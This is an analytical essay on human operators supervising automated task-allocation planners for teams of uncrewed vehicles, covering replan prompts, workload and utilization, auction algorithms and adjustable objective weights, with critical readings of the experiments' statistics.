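The labels "consenter" and "dissenter" describe whether operators followed the prompts about when to replan, so they do not measure how much operators trusted the planner's proposals. An operator who opened the comparison screen at every prompt but always cancelled would be a consenter. Someone who ignored the prompts, replanned every 20 seconds and accepted every plan would be a dissenter.

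Clare reports that "consenters", the operators who followed the prompts to replan, had significantly better performance and lower workload. Cummings and colleagues report that operators who instead ignored the prompts and imposed rapid replans increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

The number of replans alone could explain part of the difference in workload. Over the three missions, which total half an hour, a consenter who follows every prompt replans about 38 times, while an operator who replans every 20 seconds does so 90 times. If each replan takes ten seconds, the consenter spends 21% of the time replanning and the other operator 50%. Utilization includes this time, so it will be higher for the frequent replanner unless their replans are much shorter.

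The difference in performance is harder to explain, because the researchers grouped participants by what they did instead of assigning them to follow or ignore the prompts. Participants with video-game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner and performed better, but they may just have been quicker with this kind of screen. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards uncrewed aircraft in general, which might affect both effort and responses to prompts.

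Poor performance could also cause frequent replanning. An operator who has lost track of two hostile targets, for example, has a good reason to replan before the next prompt. But frequent replanning doesn't always accompany poor performance. In a later OPS-USERS experiment, the strongest performers replanned more often than the weakest.

Cummings and colleagues suggest that their findings matter for selecting and training operators. A correlation would be enough for selection if it held up in a larger sample than this one, which had nine consenters. Training operators to follow prompts makes sense only if following them improves performance, and testing that would require an experiment that assigns the behaviour at random.

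### What each replan costs

Replanning takes time from the operator's other jobs. If reviewing a proposal takes ten seconds, a review every 30 seconds uses a third of the operator's time, and one every 120 seconds uses a twelfth.

Operators' other tasks matter just as much to their total workload. These tasks took about 30% of operators' time at the start of the 20-minute OPS-USERS missions and about 45% in a later high-workload experiment. The table adds the hypothetical ten-second review to each figure.

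| Time between reviews | Reviews alone | With other jobs at 30% | With other jobs at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 33% | 63% | 78% |
| 45 seconds | 22% | 52% | 67% |
| 120 seconds | 8% | 38% | 53% |

The same interval between prompts can therefore be comfortable in a quiet mission and too short in a busy one. Cutting each review from ten seconds to five saves as much time as doubling the interval, without reducing how often the operator sees new plans. The strong performers in the later experiment spent less time on each replan, which may be how they managed to replan more.

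These calculations leave out the time it takes to switch between jobs. The comparison screen hid the map, so the operator came back to a map that had changed. If it took three seconds to find the vehicles and targets again, a ten-second review would take up thirteen seconds. At one review every 30 seconds, the share of time lost would rise from 33% to 43%.

Utilization would miss those three seconds, because it excludes monitoring.

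Frequent replanning can also waste the vehicles' time, because a new plan can redirect them or fill the gaps in which they search.

Suppose a helicopter needs 50 seconds to reach a northern search area, and the operator approves a new plan every 30 seconds. If the plans alternate between sending it north and south, it never arrives, although its sensors still cover the ground it crosses. With 120 seconds between plans, it has 70 seconds to search before it must turn round. This is an extreme case, because the planner's scoring discouraged wasted travel between tasks, but smaller course changes would still add up over a mission. A faster operator would not prevent this wasted travel, and one who could review each plan in one second might redirect the vehicles even more often.

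The fixed-interval experiment shows the combined effect of all these problems but doesn't separate them. Separating them matters for design because they need different fixes. A clearer comparison screen would shorten reviews and a second monitor would keep the map in view, but neither would help a helicopter that keeps turning round.

### Is 70% utilization too much?

Researchers who study operators of uncrewed vehicles often treat 70% utilization as the point beyond which performance suffers. Studies of people supervising automated systems have supported a limit of about that level since the late 1970s, but there is no obvious reason for performance to change suddenly at exactly 70%.

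A simple model of a queue shows why trouble starts well before 100%. Suppose jobs reach the operator at random, vary in length and average ten seconds each, and the operator does them one at a time in order of arrival. The average wait before the operator starts a job is

average job length × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

At 50% utilization, a job waits 10 seconds on average. At 70% it waits 23 seconds, at 80% it waits 40, and at 90% it waits 90. The wait rises faster as utilization increases, with no abrupt change at 70%. How much waiting a mission can tolerate depends on its jobs. A target that needs identifying within 20 seconds can wait less time than a routine message from the command centre.

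People behave in a broadly similar way. In an experiment, 74 participants supervised a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and higher utilization was associated with longer waits for the operator's attention. This supports the idea that heavy workload slows people down, but it doesn't establish that the limit is 70%.

The high-workload OPS-USERS experiment is more directly relevant to replanning. Its 31 operators each ran two ten-minute missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds and the other every 45 seconds. Both missions had twice as many targets as the standard mission, vehicles that moved five times as fast, and 71% more chat messages.

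With prompts every 30 seconds, average utilization stayed above 70% for almost the whole mission. With prompts every 45 seconds, it exceeded 70% only briefly at the start. The table, which uses an invented review time of ten seconds, gives 78% and 67%. Those figures are close, but partly by luck, because the table leaves out time spent creating search tasks.

Mission performance did not differ significantly between the two intervals. Operators with 30-second prompts also intervened more often, so the extra work brought no measurable benefit. The researchers took this as evidence that interventions become less effective once workload is too high. That is plausible, but the extra interventions might have helped little at any workload. If performance dropped sharply at 70%, the 30-second missions should have gone worse, but they did not clearly do so.

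The threshold seems most useful as a warning. Keeping an average operator busy 75% of the time leaves little slack for a burst of new targets. Even an average of 64% may include periods with no slack, for example if the operator is fully occupied for two minutes and 55% busy for the next eight. Averages across operators can also hide one who is overloaded while others have spare time.

### Giving operators a dial

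Operators differ in how much they can handle, and their workload changes during a mission. Clare and colleagues therefore let them use a dial on the map display to set the interval between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Each of the 29 participants ran three 15-minute missions, which started at intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds in varying order.

Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62%. In those missions, they changed the setting about two and a half times on average. Only two participants never used it.

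Participants were most likely to change the 120-second setting. Of the nine who used the dial in only one of their three missions, seven used it in the mission that started at 120 seconds. Clare and colleagues suggest boredom as a possible reason. This fits research on long, quiet OPS-USERS missions, where operators given different low levels of required work tended to settle at a similar level of total utilization. Operators with too little to do seem to find extra work, and they can replan at any time.

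The starting interval also had a lasting effect on the settings. The researchers averaged the settings in each mission, weighting each one by how long the operator kept it. The table gives these averages and the settings at the end of the mission. The averages exclude missions in which the operator ever turned the prompts off, and the final settings exclude missions that ended with them off.

| Starting interval | Missions with a change, out of 29 | Average interval: median / mean | Final interval: median / mean |
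|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 17 | 30 s / 65 s | 30 s / 71 s |
| 45 seconds | 16 | 45 s / 70 s | 45 s / 81 s |
| 120 seconds | 21 | 93 s / 102 s | 69 s / 94 s |

Operators tended to choose intervals close to the one they started with, which Clare and colleagues call a framing effect. It is also called anchoring, where a person's judgement stays too close to the first number they see. The differences between starting intervals were statistically significant for both the average and final settings.

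The weighted average exaggerates the effect because it includes the time before an operator first turns the dial. Suppose two operators both want a 60-second interval and change the setting after three minutes of a 15-minute mission. If one starts at 30 seconds and the other at 120, their averages are 54 and 72 seconds, a difference of 18 seconds despite the same preference.

The final settings avoid that problem, but they mix operators who chose a new interval with operators who never used the dial. Removing the missions where the operator never used the dial from the published averages leaves an average final interval of about 105 seconds after a 30-second start, 112 after a 45-second start and 83 after a 120-second start. The remaining operators did not stay close to the starting value, and they ended with longer intervals after the two short starts than after the long one.

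This does not rule out anchoring, because people who wanted something close to the starting interval had no reason to change it. Those who used the dial probably disliked the starting value most. Still, the difference in final settings seems to come mainly from operators leaving the dial alone. Nobody adjusted it in 38% of the missions, so designers can't rely on most operators to fine-tune the interval and need to choose the default carefully.

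Maere, Clare and Cummings interpret the settings differently in an earlier summary of the same experiment, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. They write that operators favoured particular intervals, whatever interval they started with. That fits the operators who used the dial better than it fits the whole group.

The starting interval made no significant difference to the average time between replans, but it did affect how much operators varied. The standard deviation of their average replanning intervals was 6.5 seconds when the starting interval was 30 seconds and 13 seconds when it was 120 seconds. The longer starting interval seems to have left operators more room to follow their own habits.

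The correlation between the prompt interval operators set and how often they replanned was only 0.325, which is too weak to support Clare and colleagues' statement that the two aligned closely. Many operators must have replanned well before or well after their own prompts.

### Equal workload, unequal results

Neither utilization nor operators' ratings of their workload differed significantly between the three starting intervals. Clare and colleagues attribute this to the dial, since shorter fixed intervals had raised utilization in the earlier experiment. The dial probably helped, but the new experiment had no comparison group without it. The missions were also longer than in the earlier experiment, and all the operators had used the system before, so practice could have made them better at ignoring prompts when they were busy.

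The statistical test also treated the 87 missions as if 87 different people had run them, although each participant ran three. Comparing each person's missions with one another would have removed much of the variation between people and made a real difference in workload easier to detect. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weaker evidence of equal workload than it seems.

Mission performance differed with the starting interval. Operators found fewer targets and tracked them for less of the time when they started with prompts every 30 seconds than when they started with prompts every 45 or 120. They destroyed the most hostile targets after starting at 45 seconds. Area coverage was about the same in all three cases. Clare and colleagues conclude that 45 seconds gave the best overall performance, but its only advantage over 120 seconds was in the number of hostile targets destroyed.

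These results are puzzling. The 30-second start did not increase replanning or utilization, though it should have increased at least one of them if frequent replanning harms a mission by taking up the operator's time. The average interval that operators set also did not correlate with any measure of performance.

The prompts may have been distracting. An operator who left the dial at 30 seconds would get about 30 lights and sounds in a mission, compared with seven at 120 seconds. Noticing a prompt and deciding to ignore it takes attention, but utilization would not include that effort.

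The timing of replans could also matter. Operators who disliked the 30-second setting had to work with it early in the mission, when all the targets were still hidden, until they found a moment to change it. A few badly timed replans in that period could harm performance more than the same number later, and the average for the whole mission would not show them.

Differences between the missions could also explain the result. Clare and colleagues used three scenarios, which they describe as similar in difficulty, but they do not report how they matched scenarios to starting intervals. If the 30-second start always came with the same scenario, slightly harder-to-find targets in it could have produced the result even if the prompts had no effect. The hostile-target results lend this explanation some support, because there is no obvious reason why 45 seconds should beat both a shorter and a longer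 interval. Rotating the scenarios among the intervals would show whether they were responsible.

The best rate also appears to depend on the mission's goal. Maere and colleagues report that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking. This may be because frequent approvals put new attack tasks into effect sooner, while tracking depends on vehicles returning to each target on time. But operators chose how much to replan, and their choice may have depended on how many targets they had found. If the trade-off is real, a commander who mainly wants to keep watch on several targets should prefer fewer replans than one who wants to destroy them quickly.

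### Prompts that follow a clock

Both experiments controlled the operator's workload by spacing the prompts artificially. The system held back prompts until the next interval ended, so a prompt could arrive late for an urgent task or interrupt the operator for a small gain.

In the version of OPS-USERS that prompts operators when a new plan scores at least 5% higher, the timing of prompts depends on the mission. Prompts are likely to bunch up when several things change at once, which is also when operators have new targets to identify and messages to read. An average of one prompt every two minutes could mean ten quiet minutes followed by five prompts in a row, which would be far harder to handle than five evenly spaced prompts. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the harm from frequent interruptions than about the benefit of a well-timed one.

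A designer could limit the bunching by delaying minor prompts, but not urgent ones, while the operator is identifying a target or approving a launch. Each prompt would then need some measure of urgency besides the plan score. A dial would not provide one, because it changes how often prompts appear regardless of what the planner has found.

The dial experiment also tested a narrow group for a short time. Its participants were 18 to 31 years old, about a third had military experience, and each spent 45 minutes on the test missions. An operator several hours into a shift may tolerate fewer interruptions or welcome them after a long stretch with nothing to do.

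## When an operator's change conflicts with the planner's assumptions

Operators often open the planner's proposal because they want something that isn't in it. Cummings and colleagues report that even the consenters in the fixed-interval experiment changed about a third of the proposals. Some changes fit the planner's scoring and others conflict with it, and the operator can't always tell from the screen which is which.

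### What one added task displaces

Adding a search task in effect forces the vehicles to redistribute their work, and the coastal auction shows how far the effects can spread. Aircraft A starts at 30 km and aircraft B at 60 km. Each flies one kilometre a minute and can hold two tasks. The auction assigned A the harbour at 0 km, and B the lighthouse at 50 km and then the bridge at 105 km, for a total of 195 points.

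Before the aircraft set off, the operator asks for a search of a cove at 85 km. Like the other tasks, it is worth 100 points minus one for each minute an aircraft takes to arrive. If the auction restarts, B still claims the lighthouse first. The cove would then add 55 points to B's route and the bridge only 35, so B takes the cove and has no room left for the bridge. A has room, but after visiting the harbour it would reach the bridge 135 minutes into the mission. The visit would lose points by then, so no aircraft goes to the bridge.

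The operator could instead mark the search as high priority, which in this example doubles its starting value to 200. B now claims the cove first. A detour to the lighthouse would delay the cove search by 20 minutes, so B's bid for the lighthouse falls from 90 to 70, and A wins it with 80. A then adds the harbour and B adds the bridge. The table counts the cove at its normal value throughout so the scores are comparable.

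| Request | A's route | B's route | Left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harbour | Lighthouse, bridge | – | 195 |
| Cove at normal priority | Harbour | Lighthouse, cove | Bridge | 215 |
| Cove at high priority | Lighthouse, harbour | Cove, bridge | – | 240 |

At normal priority, the score rises by 20 points even though the mission loses the bridge, so an operator who looks only at the score could miss the loss. An added task can also lower the score. If the cove started at 40 points, the auction would leave it out, and even the best plan that included it would score 180.

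When the operator exaggerates the cove's priority, the auction produces a better plan, even when scored with the original values. The auction is greedy, so without the change B claims the lighthouse early, which makes the plan worse. The inflated priority prevents that claim.

A participant in Clare and colleagues' experiment on changing objectives described something similar: "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Another complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. The normal-priority plan would look like that after half an hour, when A has finished at the harbour and has nothing to do while the bridge remains unassigned.

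In OPS-USERS, a vehicle may also be idle because it is the wrong type for the task, needs its remaining fuel to get home, or is due back at a tracked target soon. The operator may have chosen before the mission to have idle vehicles wait rather than search, or may not have approved a plan that includes the task. The planner's rules allow all of these, but a greedy search can also produce a poor plan without breaking those rules, so the operator's complaint about the idle vehicle could still be justified.

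### When the better plan scores worse

In the original three-task example, suppose the operator learns that a ferry will pass under the bridge in 50 minutes and wants an aircraft there first. In the 195-point plan, B reaches the bridge after 65 minutes. If B flies straight there, it arrives after 45 minutes, and A can visit the lighthouse and then the harbour. This plan is better for the mission, but it scores only 165 because the formula has no term for the ferry.

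Even after the operator's change was approved, the planner would keep prompting the operator to return to the old plan, because that plan scores 18% higher, which is above both the 5% and the 10% threshold for a replan prompt. The prompts would stop after two to four minutes, depending on the threshold, once the aircraft had flown so far that turning back would no longer raise the score enough to trigger a prompt.

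A deadline solves this problem. Operators can give an OPS-USERS search task a time window, and a planner that treated the 50 minutes as a requirement would stop proposing the old plan. But this helps only with concerns the operator can express as a place, a time or a priority. An operator who suspects that two boats are working together, for example, can't express that in any of these ways.

Schedulers in other fields have the same limitation. Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network that recommended plans even when none could satisfy every constraint. The user picked the best plan, corrected its mistakes and added emergency requests. The scheduler's designers argued that a formula written in advance was unlikely to capture everything a person wants. People probably don't just add up their goals, and the algorithm lacks some of the information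 they use.

### Changes that come too quickly

Even sensible changes can do harm if each one arrives before the vehicles have responded to the last. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) studied this in robot swarms, large groups of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. "Neglect benevolence" means that the operator may do better by leaving the swarm alone for a while after a command, so that it can settle. It differs from the older idea of neglect tolerance, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops.

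Twenty-one participants each guided 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres wide, looking for 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. Whenever a participant sent a new heading, each robot received it with a random error. The robots then averaged their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds until they all had the same heading.

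Each participant worked with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions. The table gives the averages. Higher connectivity means a more tightly linked swarm.

| Condition | Commands | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

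With the delay, participants gave about a third fewer commands and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence, but it supports the idea only for connectivity, not for finding targets. Participants with the plain delay found significantly fewer targets, probably because they were steering with out-of-date information. The prediction made up for most of this loss, but participants who had it still found no more targets than those without a delay. A direct test of neglect benevolence would be to have people wait between commands when there is no delay.

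*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* later proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of systems described by linear equations, and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* reported that people can learn to time their commands almost optimally, and that suitable displays help them do so.

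The comparison with OPS-USERS is limited. Its auction settles in under a second, much faster than anyone can replan, so operators are unlikely to interrupt the algorithm itself. Instead, they interrupt vehicles that are still on their way to their tasks.

The planner can also interrupt the vehicles without operator input. If two targets have nearly equal scores, a small measurement error can reverse their order and send an aircraft back and forth between them, which engineers call churn. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues simulated this in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (2009), using two aircraft and three targets with noisy values. One aircraft kept switching among all three targets before settling on the wrong one.

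Alighanbari and How had earlier developed a filtering method that penalized plans for changing assignments. Bertuccelli and colleagues turned the penalty into a bonus, which is easier to combine with CBBA:

adjusted score = estimated score + bonus, if the aircraft already holds the task

For example, an aircraft might estimate the values of two targets at 52 and 50 points, then 49 and 51, then 53 and 50. Without a bonus for its current target, it turns towards the second target and then back to the first. With a bonus of 5, it keeps going to the first, because 49 + 5 is more than 51.

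The auction still converges with the bonus. In the simulation, the bonus let the aircraft settle on the right target after a little early switching. These preliminary results came from very small examples and don't establish how large the bonus should be in a real mission. A bonus of 5 also suppresses a real gain of 4, even when the operator created that gain by raising a priority. The operator would then see the change have no effect. A designer could avoid this by suspending the bonus for any task the operator has just edited.

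The threshold for replan prompts has a similar effect on the strategic plan, since small gains don't trigger a prompt. It doesn't protect the plan when an operator replans without being prompted.

### When one task depends on another

CBBA's guarantees rely on diminishing gains. Bertuccelli and colleagues show that this condition holds when a task's score shrinks by a fixed proportion with every minute of delay, whatever fixed value each task starts with. With this scoring, an operator can give a search any fixed priority without losing the guarantees.

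Linking tasks is different. Suppose the operator wants both shores of a strait searched because searching only one would be nearly useless. The west shore alone is worth 10 points to aircraft A, which is near it, and the east shore alone is worth 12 to aircraft B, which is near that one. The far shore alone is worth nothing to either aircraft, but both shores together are worth 30.

Aircraft A bids 10 for the west shore and then 20 for the east. Aircraft B bids 12 for the east shore and then 18 for the west. Each aircraft loses its near shore to the other's higher bid and must then drop the far shore too, because it added that task later. After exchanging these updates, they make the same bids again, so the auction never ends.

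The extension of CBBA by Whitten and colleagues prevents this by recording the links between tasks. One task may depend on another, two tasks may depend on each other, or one may rule out the other. Tasks can also have timing rules, such as having to start before, during or after another task. Vehicles share their planned arrival times so they can follow these rules.

If task A depends on task B but B does not depend on A, a vehicle can bid on A only after some vehicle has claimed B. If the two tasks depend on each other, this rule would leave both unclaimed, so a vehicle may claim A provisionally and wait for a bid on B. If no bid comes within a set number of rounds, the vehicle gives up A. After enough failed attempts, it may bid on A only when every task A depends on has been claimed.

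In simulations with ordinary tasks, CBBA has usually scored over 90% of the best possible score, although it is only guaranteed to reach half. Whitten and colleagues report that their extension for linked tasks beat ordinary CBBA in a simulated mission, particularly when there were many tasks. They caution that good performance and convergence both depend on the settings. Vehicles that give up too soon avoid linked tasks, while waiting too long slows the auction.

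In *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation*, Johnson, Choi and colleagues keep the links inside each vehicle's scoring. A vehicle still ranks tasks by their full value to it, but the bids it shares must look as if each added task is worth no more than the last. In the strait example, A could then announce no more than 10 for its second task, and B no more than 12. B would win both shores and the auction would end.

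In OPS-USERS, the armed aircraft can attack only a hostile target that the team has already found and tracked, so the system doesn't create the attack task until then. This ordering doesn't help when two tasks must happen at the same time. If an operator wanted one vehicle to watch a road while another searched beside it, the operator could create two search tasks with the same time window, but the planner might accept one and leave out the other.

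### Requests beyond the planner's horizon

An operator's request sometimes seems to conflict with the planner's assumptions only because a vehicle searching in its spare time plans just four waypoints ahead. Suppose each nearby cell has a 2% chance of containing an undiscovered target, and four cells beyond the sixth waypoint have a 15% chance each. Over ten waypoints, the chances would total 20% if the vehicle stayed nearby and 72% if it flew to the distant cells and searched them. It stays nearby because none of the routes it compares reach those cells.

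An operator who asks for a search of the distant cells is correcting the planner, even though the request takes the vehicle off the route the planner calculated as best. The plan score can't show whether the operator chose well, because the original objective function counts a search task by its priority, so a search of a likely hiding place and a search of empty water can add the same number of points. A more useful test is whether the operator has information that the planner lacks. An operator who has watched a boat disappear behind an island may well have it, but one who thinks a vehicle is returning for fuel too early probably doesn't, since the planner has the fuel figures.

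### Requirements, preferences and repairs

A planner can treat an operator's request as a hard constraint, which every plan must satisfy, or as a soft preference, which adds to the score of plans that satisfy it. A hard constraint makes the outcome predictable for that task, but the planner may sacrifice any other task to meet it. Each further constraint makes it more likely that no plan can satisfy them all. In an auction-based planner, a designer could let the operator bid on behalf of a particular vehicle, which would fix that assignment and let the auction assign the remaining tasks.

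Soft preferences can have abrupt effects. In the coastal example, the auction leaves out the cove if the cove's starting value is below 80 points. Between 80 and 115, it includes the cove and drops the bridge. Above 115, it covers all four places. Raising the value from 90 to 110 would change nothing, but raising it to 120 would give both aircraft new routes. OPS-USERS operators have only three priority levels, so they could easily find that none of them produces the plan they want.

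The result also depends on how much of the existing plan the vehicles reconsider. For the high-priority cove search, the table compares keeping every task, replanning partially with the method of Buckman and colleagues, and restarting fully. The table again counts the cove at its normal value.

| Tasks released | A's route | B's route | Left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harbour, cove | Lighthouse, bridge | – | 180 |
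| Last one each aircraft added | Harbour | Lighthouse, cove | Bridge | 215 |
| All | Lighthouse, harbour | Cove, bridge | – | 240 |

If the aircraft keep all their tasks, only A has room for the cove, and it gets there after 115 minutes. This fulfils the request, but an operator who marked the search as high priority would want it sooner. The full restart gets an aircraft there in 25 minutes, but it also moves the lighthouse from B to A and delays the harbour visit by 40 minutes.

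Repairing the plan changes less than rebuilding it, so the operator can more easily see what a request did. Bertuccelli and colleagues suggest that constant reassignment may lead operators to make more errors. For a team as small as the one in OPS-USERS, the ground station has time to calculate both a repaired and a rebuilt plan and show what each would leave out. With many vehicles or a poor network, the time saved by a repair would matter more.

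### Explaining why a task does not fit

OPS-USERS does not show why a what-if assignment fails, but its planner is fast enough to look for the cause by retrying the assignment with one restriction lifted at a time. If the task fits when the vehicles have extra fuel, fuel was an obstacle. Clare and colleagues mention a similar approach for overfull schedules, in which people relax a constraint and compare the results.

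That test can mislead when the planner is greedy. In the plan with the cove at normal priority, the bridge is unassigned. If B could hold three tasks instead of two, it would take the bridge, so the test would identify B's limit as the cause. But the aircraft can cover all four places within their limits, and the auction fails to find that plan. An operator who accepted the explanation might give up on the bridge unnecessarily. The explanation should distinguish between a task that cannot fit and one that the planner failed to place.

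Operators seem to want reasons. Clare and colleagues cite an experiment by Hanson and colleagues in which people scheduling several uncrewed aircraft with an algorithm wanted to understand its recommendations better. They tended to think more about overall goals and tactics than about numbers, so a list of bids would probably not help them much. An explanation such as "Sending an aircraft to the cove means that nobody checks the bridge" would be more useful, because the operator can judge whether the exchange is worthwhile.

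The comparison screen let participants probe the planner by trying changes, but some still found its decisions hard to follow. Clare and colleagues conclude that trust fell when a plan seemed illogical, regardless of the plan's quality. They base this on a few participants' written comments. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between versions of the screen. Participants had only about 45 minutes of training and knew little about how the algorithm worked, so better training might have prevented some complaints.

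## Letting the operator change what the planner optimises

An operator who keeps disagreeing with the planner's proposals can repair them one task at a time or change the formula behind them. The usual formula for combining several goals is a weighted sum:

plan score = (weight 1 × quantity 1) + (weight 2 × quantity 2) + …

Each quantity measures how well a plan serves one goal, and its weight sets how much that goal counts.

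Suppose the planner has two candidate plans. "Wide search" would cover 60% of the map and assign vehicles to track 30% of the known targets. "Close watch" would cover 40% and track 90%. The plans are otherwise equal. In OPS-USERS, a goal has a weight of 1.0 if the operator selects it and usually 0.05 if the operator does not.

| Goals selected | Weight on coverage | Weight on tracking | Wide search | Close watch |
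|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.615 | 0.445 |
| Area coverage and tracking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.900 | 1.300 |
| Tracking | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.330 | 0.920 |

Only one weight differs between the top and middle rows, but the change reverses the ranking of the two plans. Both scores also rise, although neither plan has improved, so an operator can't usefully compare scores from before and after a change of weights.

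In the middle row, the two goals have equal weights, but tracking determines which plan scores higher because the plans differ by 60 percentage points on tracking and only 20 on coverage. The same effect could explain why, as Clare reports, three of the 20 participants who could change the weights thought the planner favoured some goals, although the researchers had told them that all selected goals counted equally. A weighted sum can behave this way when it works as designed, though Clare suspects a fault in the automation.

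When coverage has a weight of 1.0, the ranking reverses once the weight on tracking passes one-third. An operator cannot make tracking count a quarter as much as coverage, because the only available weights are 0.05 and 1.0. Clare and colleagues used on/off choices to avoid anchoring. They suggest that later versions could let operators rank the goals or rate them high, medium or low.

The other three goals are search and loiter tasks, hostile destruction and fuel efficiency. When the operator selects fuel efficiency, the vehicles travel more slowly and refuel less often. If fuel use per minute rises with the square of speed, a vehicle that slows by 20% uses 20% less fuel per kilometre, but each trip takes 25% longer.

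When the operator has not selected hostile destruction as an objective, its weight is zero instead of 0.05, because even that small weight would let a plan with an attack score higher than an otherwise identical plan without one.

### Thirty operators, three interfaces

Clare and colleagues tested these controls with 30 participants, ten on each of three interfaces. The fixed interface kept the original formula, which scores plans by how many tasks they assign, weighted by priority. The single-goal interface let operators select one of the five goals at a time, and the combination interface let them select any number. Each participant ran both versions of the 20-minute mission, one with steady rules of engagement and one with changing rules.

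The table gives the averages from Clare's thesis on the experiment, with the steady mission before the slash and the changing mission after it.

| Measure | Fixed | Single goal | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 61% / 60% | 62% / 61% | 64% / 63% |
| Targets found | 72% / 90% | 87% / 91% | 84% / 89% |
| Time targets tracked | 90% / 88% | 85% / 85% | 91% / 89% |
| Chat questions answered correctly | 80% / 70% | 75% / 85% | 95% / 95% |
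| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 40% / 47% | 63% / 77% | 65% / 90% |
| Own performance, rated 1 to 5 | 2.8 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.7 |

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the interfaces. The largest gap was in targets found during the steady mission, where the fixed group trailed the other two by 12 to 15 percentage points. The significance test combined both missions, and in the changing mission all three groups found about 90% of targets. Taken alone, the steady-mission gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but such gaps are easy to find by looking through the results afterwards.

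Even if the gap is real, operators' choices may have little to do with it. The original formula had no term for area coverage, while the researchers chose the five new quantities to match the measures they used to judge the mission. Clare and colleagues leave open whether operators achieved something the automation could not or started with a better formula. A fourth group with the new quantities and fixed weights would help answer that.

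### Awareness, workload and confidence

The combination group seemed to follow the mission better. Two chat questions tested this in the changing mission, and the group's ten members gave one wrong answer in total (a score of 95%), while the fixed group gave six. Both groups with adjustable weights were also better at relabelling unknown targets after intelligence arrived. Clare and colleagues suggest that choosing goals kept operators more involved in the mission.

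A flaw in the fixed interface complicates the comparison. When the rules forbade attacks, its users could not stop the planner from proposing them. They had to refuse each launch, which also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten users did this at least once in the changing mission, and nine did it at least twice. This happened once across all the missions with adjustable weights. The researchers therefore left the fixed group out of their comparison of hostile targets destroyed in the changing mission.

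The same flaw may have lowered the fixed group's relabelling score in that mission. It can't explain the gap in the steady mission, where the rules allowed attacks from the start.

It could also explain some of the evidence on workload. Almost four minutes into the changing mission, the fixed group took an average of 22 seconds to answer a question, while the other groups each averaged 9. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign that adjustable weights left operators with spare mental capacity, but the fixed group had to refuse attacks at that time. A question after 18 minutes, when attacks were allowed, is better evidence. The combination group answered it in about 6 seconds and the fixed group in about 12. Response times did not differ significantly in the steady mission, and utilization did not differ significantly in either mission.

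Operators with the combination interface rated their performance and confidence higher than the other groups did, but they did not perform measurably better overall. Having more control may have made them feel more successful than they were. Participants also still wanted direct control, with 53% of all participants writing that they wanted to assign vehicles to certain tasks themselves.

### The cost of choosing one goal

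Operators with the single-goal interface changed the objective function an average of 28.3 times per mission (once every 42 seconds), compared with 12.4 times (once every 97 seconds) for the combination group. The rules often set several goals at once, such as tracking targets closely while saving fuel, and single-goal users could pursue them only by switching back and forth.

The single-goal group did well when the rules put one goal first. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the priority was to find new targets, it found 7.0 on average, against 5.9 for the combination group and 5.8 for the fixed group. Clare and colleagues think having to pick one goal kept the planner focused on it.

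This explanation has two problems. The combination group could have selected area coverage alone and had exactly the same planner. The single-goal group also did not cover significantly more of the map in those five minutes, although its selected goal should have had that effect. At most, its users gained a head start, since all three groups had found about nine of the ten targets by the end.

Three single-goal users also broke the rules of engagement by destroying a hostile target in the first ten minutes, while nobody in the other two groups did. If three rule-breakers were distributed at random among the 30 participants, all three would be in the single-goal group about 3% of the time. Clare and colleagues suspect that the constant switching made errors more likely, though they also mention inexperience, training and poor design.

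Setting the weight to zero by default did not prevent these attacks, because an operator could select hostile destruction by mistake or too early. Requiring the operator to approve the launch did not prevent them either. The fixed group made no such mistake, although it faced more proposals to attack. A simple safeguard would be to lock the hostile-destruction option whenever the rules forbid attacks.

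Clare counts about 36 statistical tests in the analysis. At the usual 5% threshold, around two would appear significant even if the interfaces and missions made no difference. After a strict correction for the number of tests, Clare lists only the self-ratings and the number of changes to the objective function as differing significantly between interfaces. The results on awareness and early target-finding are therefore worth testing again, but they are weak grounds for choosing an interface.

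Operators found 11% more targets in the changing mission than in the steady one, although they were busier. The new rules every five minutes may have reminded them what to do, or the targets may have been easier to find, since they were placed differently in the two missions. The fixed group, which had no control over the formula, improved most, from 72% to 90%. Clear instructions may therefore help operators even when the planner's goals stay the same.

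### When people want something the instructions leave out

In OPS-USERS, the interface offered options that matched the goals stated in the rules of engagement. In an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues describe, six participants planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft before take-off. With some interfaces, they could use sliders to weight five factors: target value, risk, share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions told them to maximise target value and minimise time, but some brought other goals.

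An interface that did not let participants change the weights produced the best plans by those two criteria. But participants rated the interface that gave them the most control highest, and they trusted its solutions more.

People may have made the plans worse by setting the sliders badly or forgetting the instructions. Or they may have made sensible plans whose strengths the two criteria did not measure. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had considered more than value and time.

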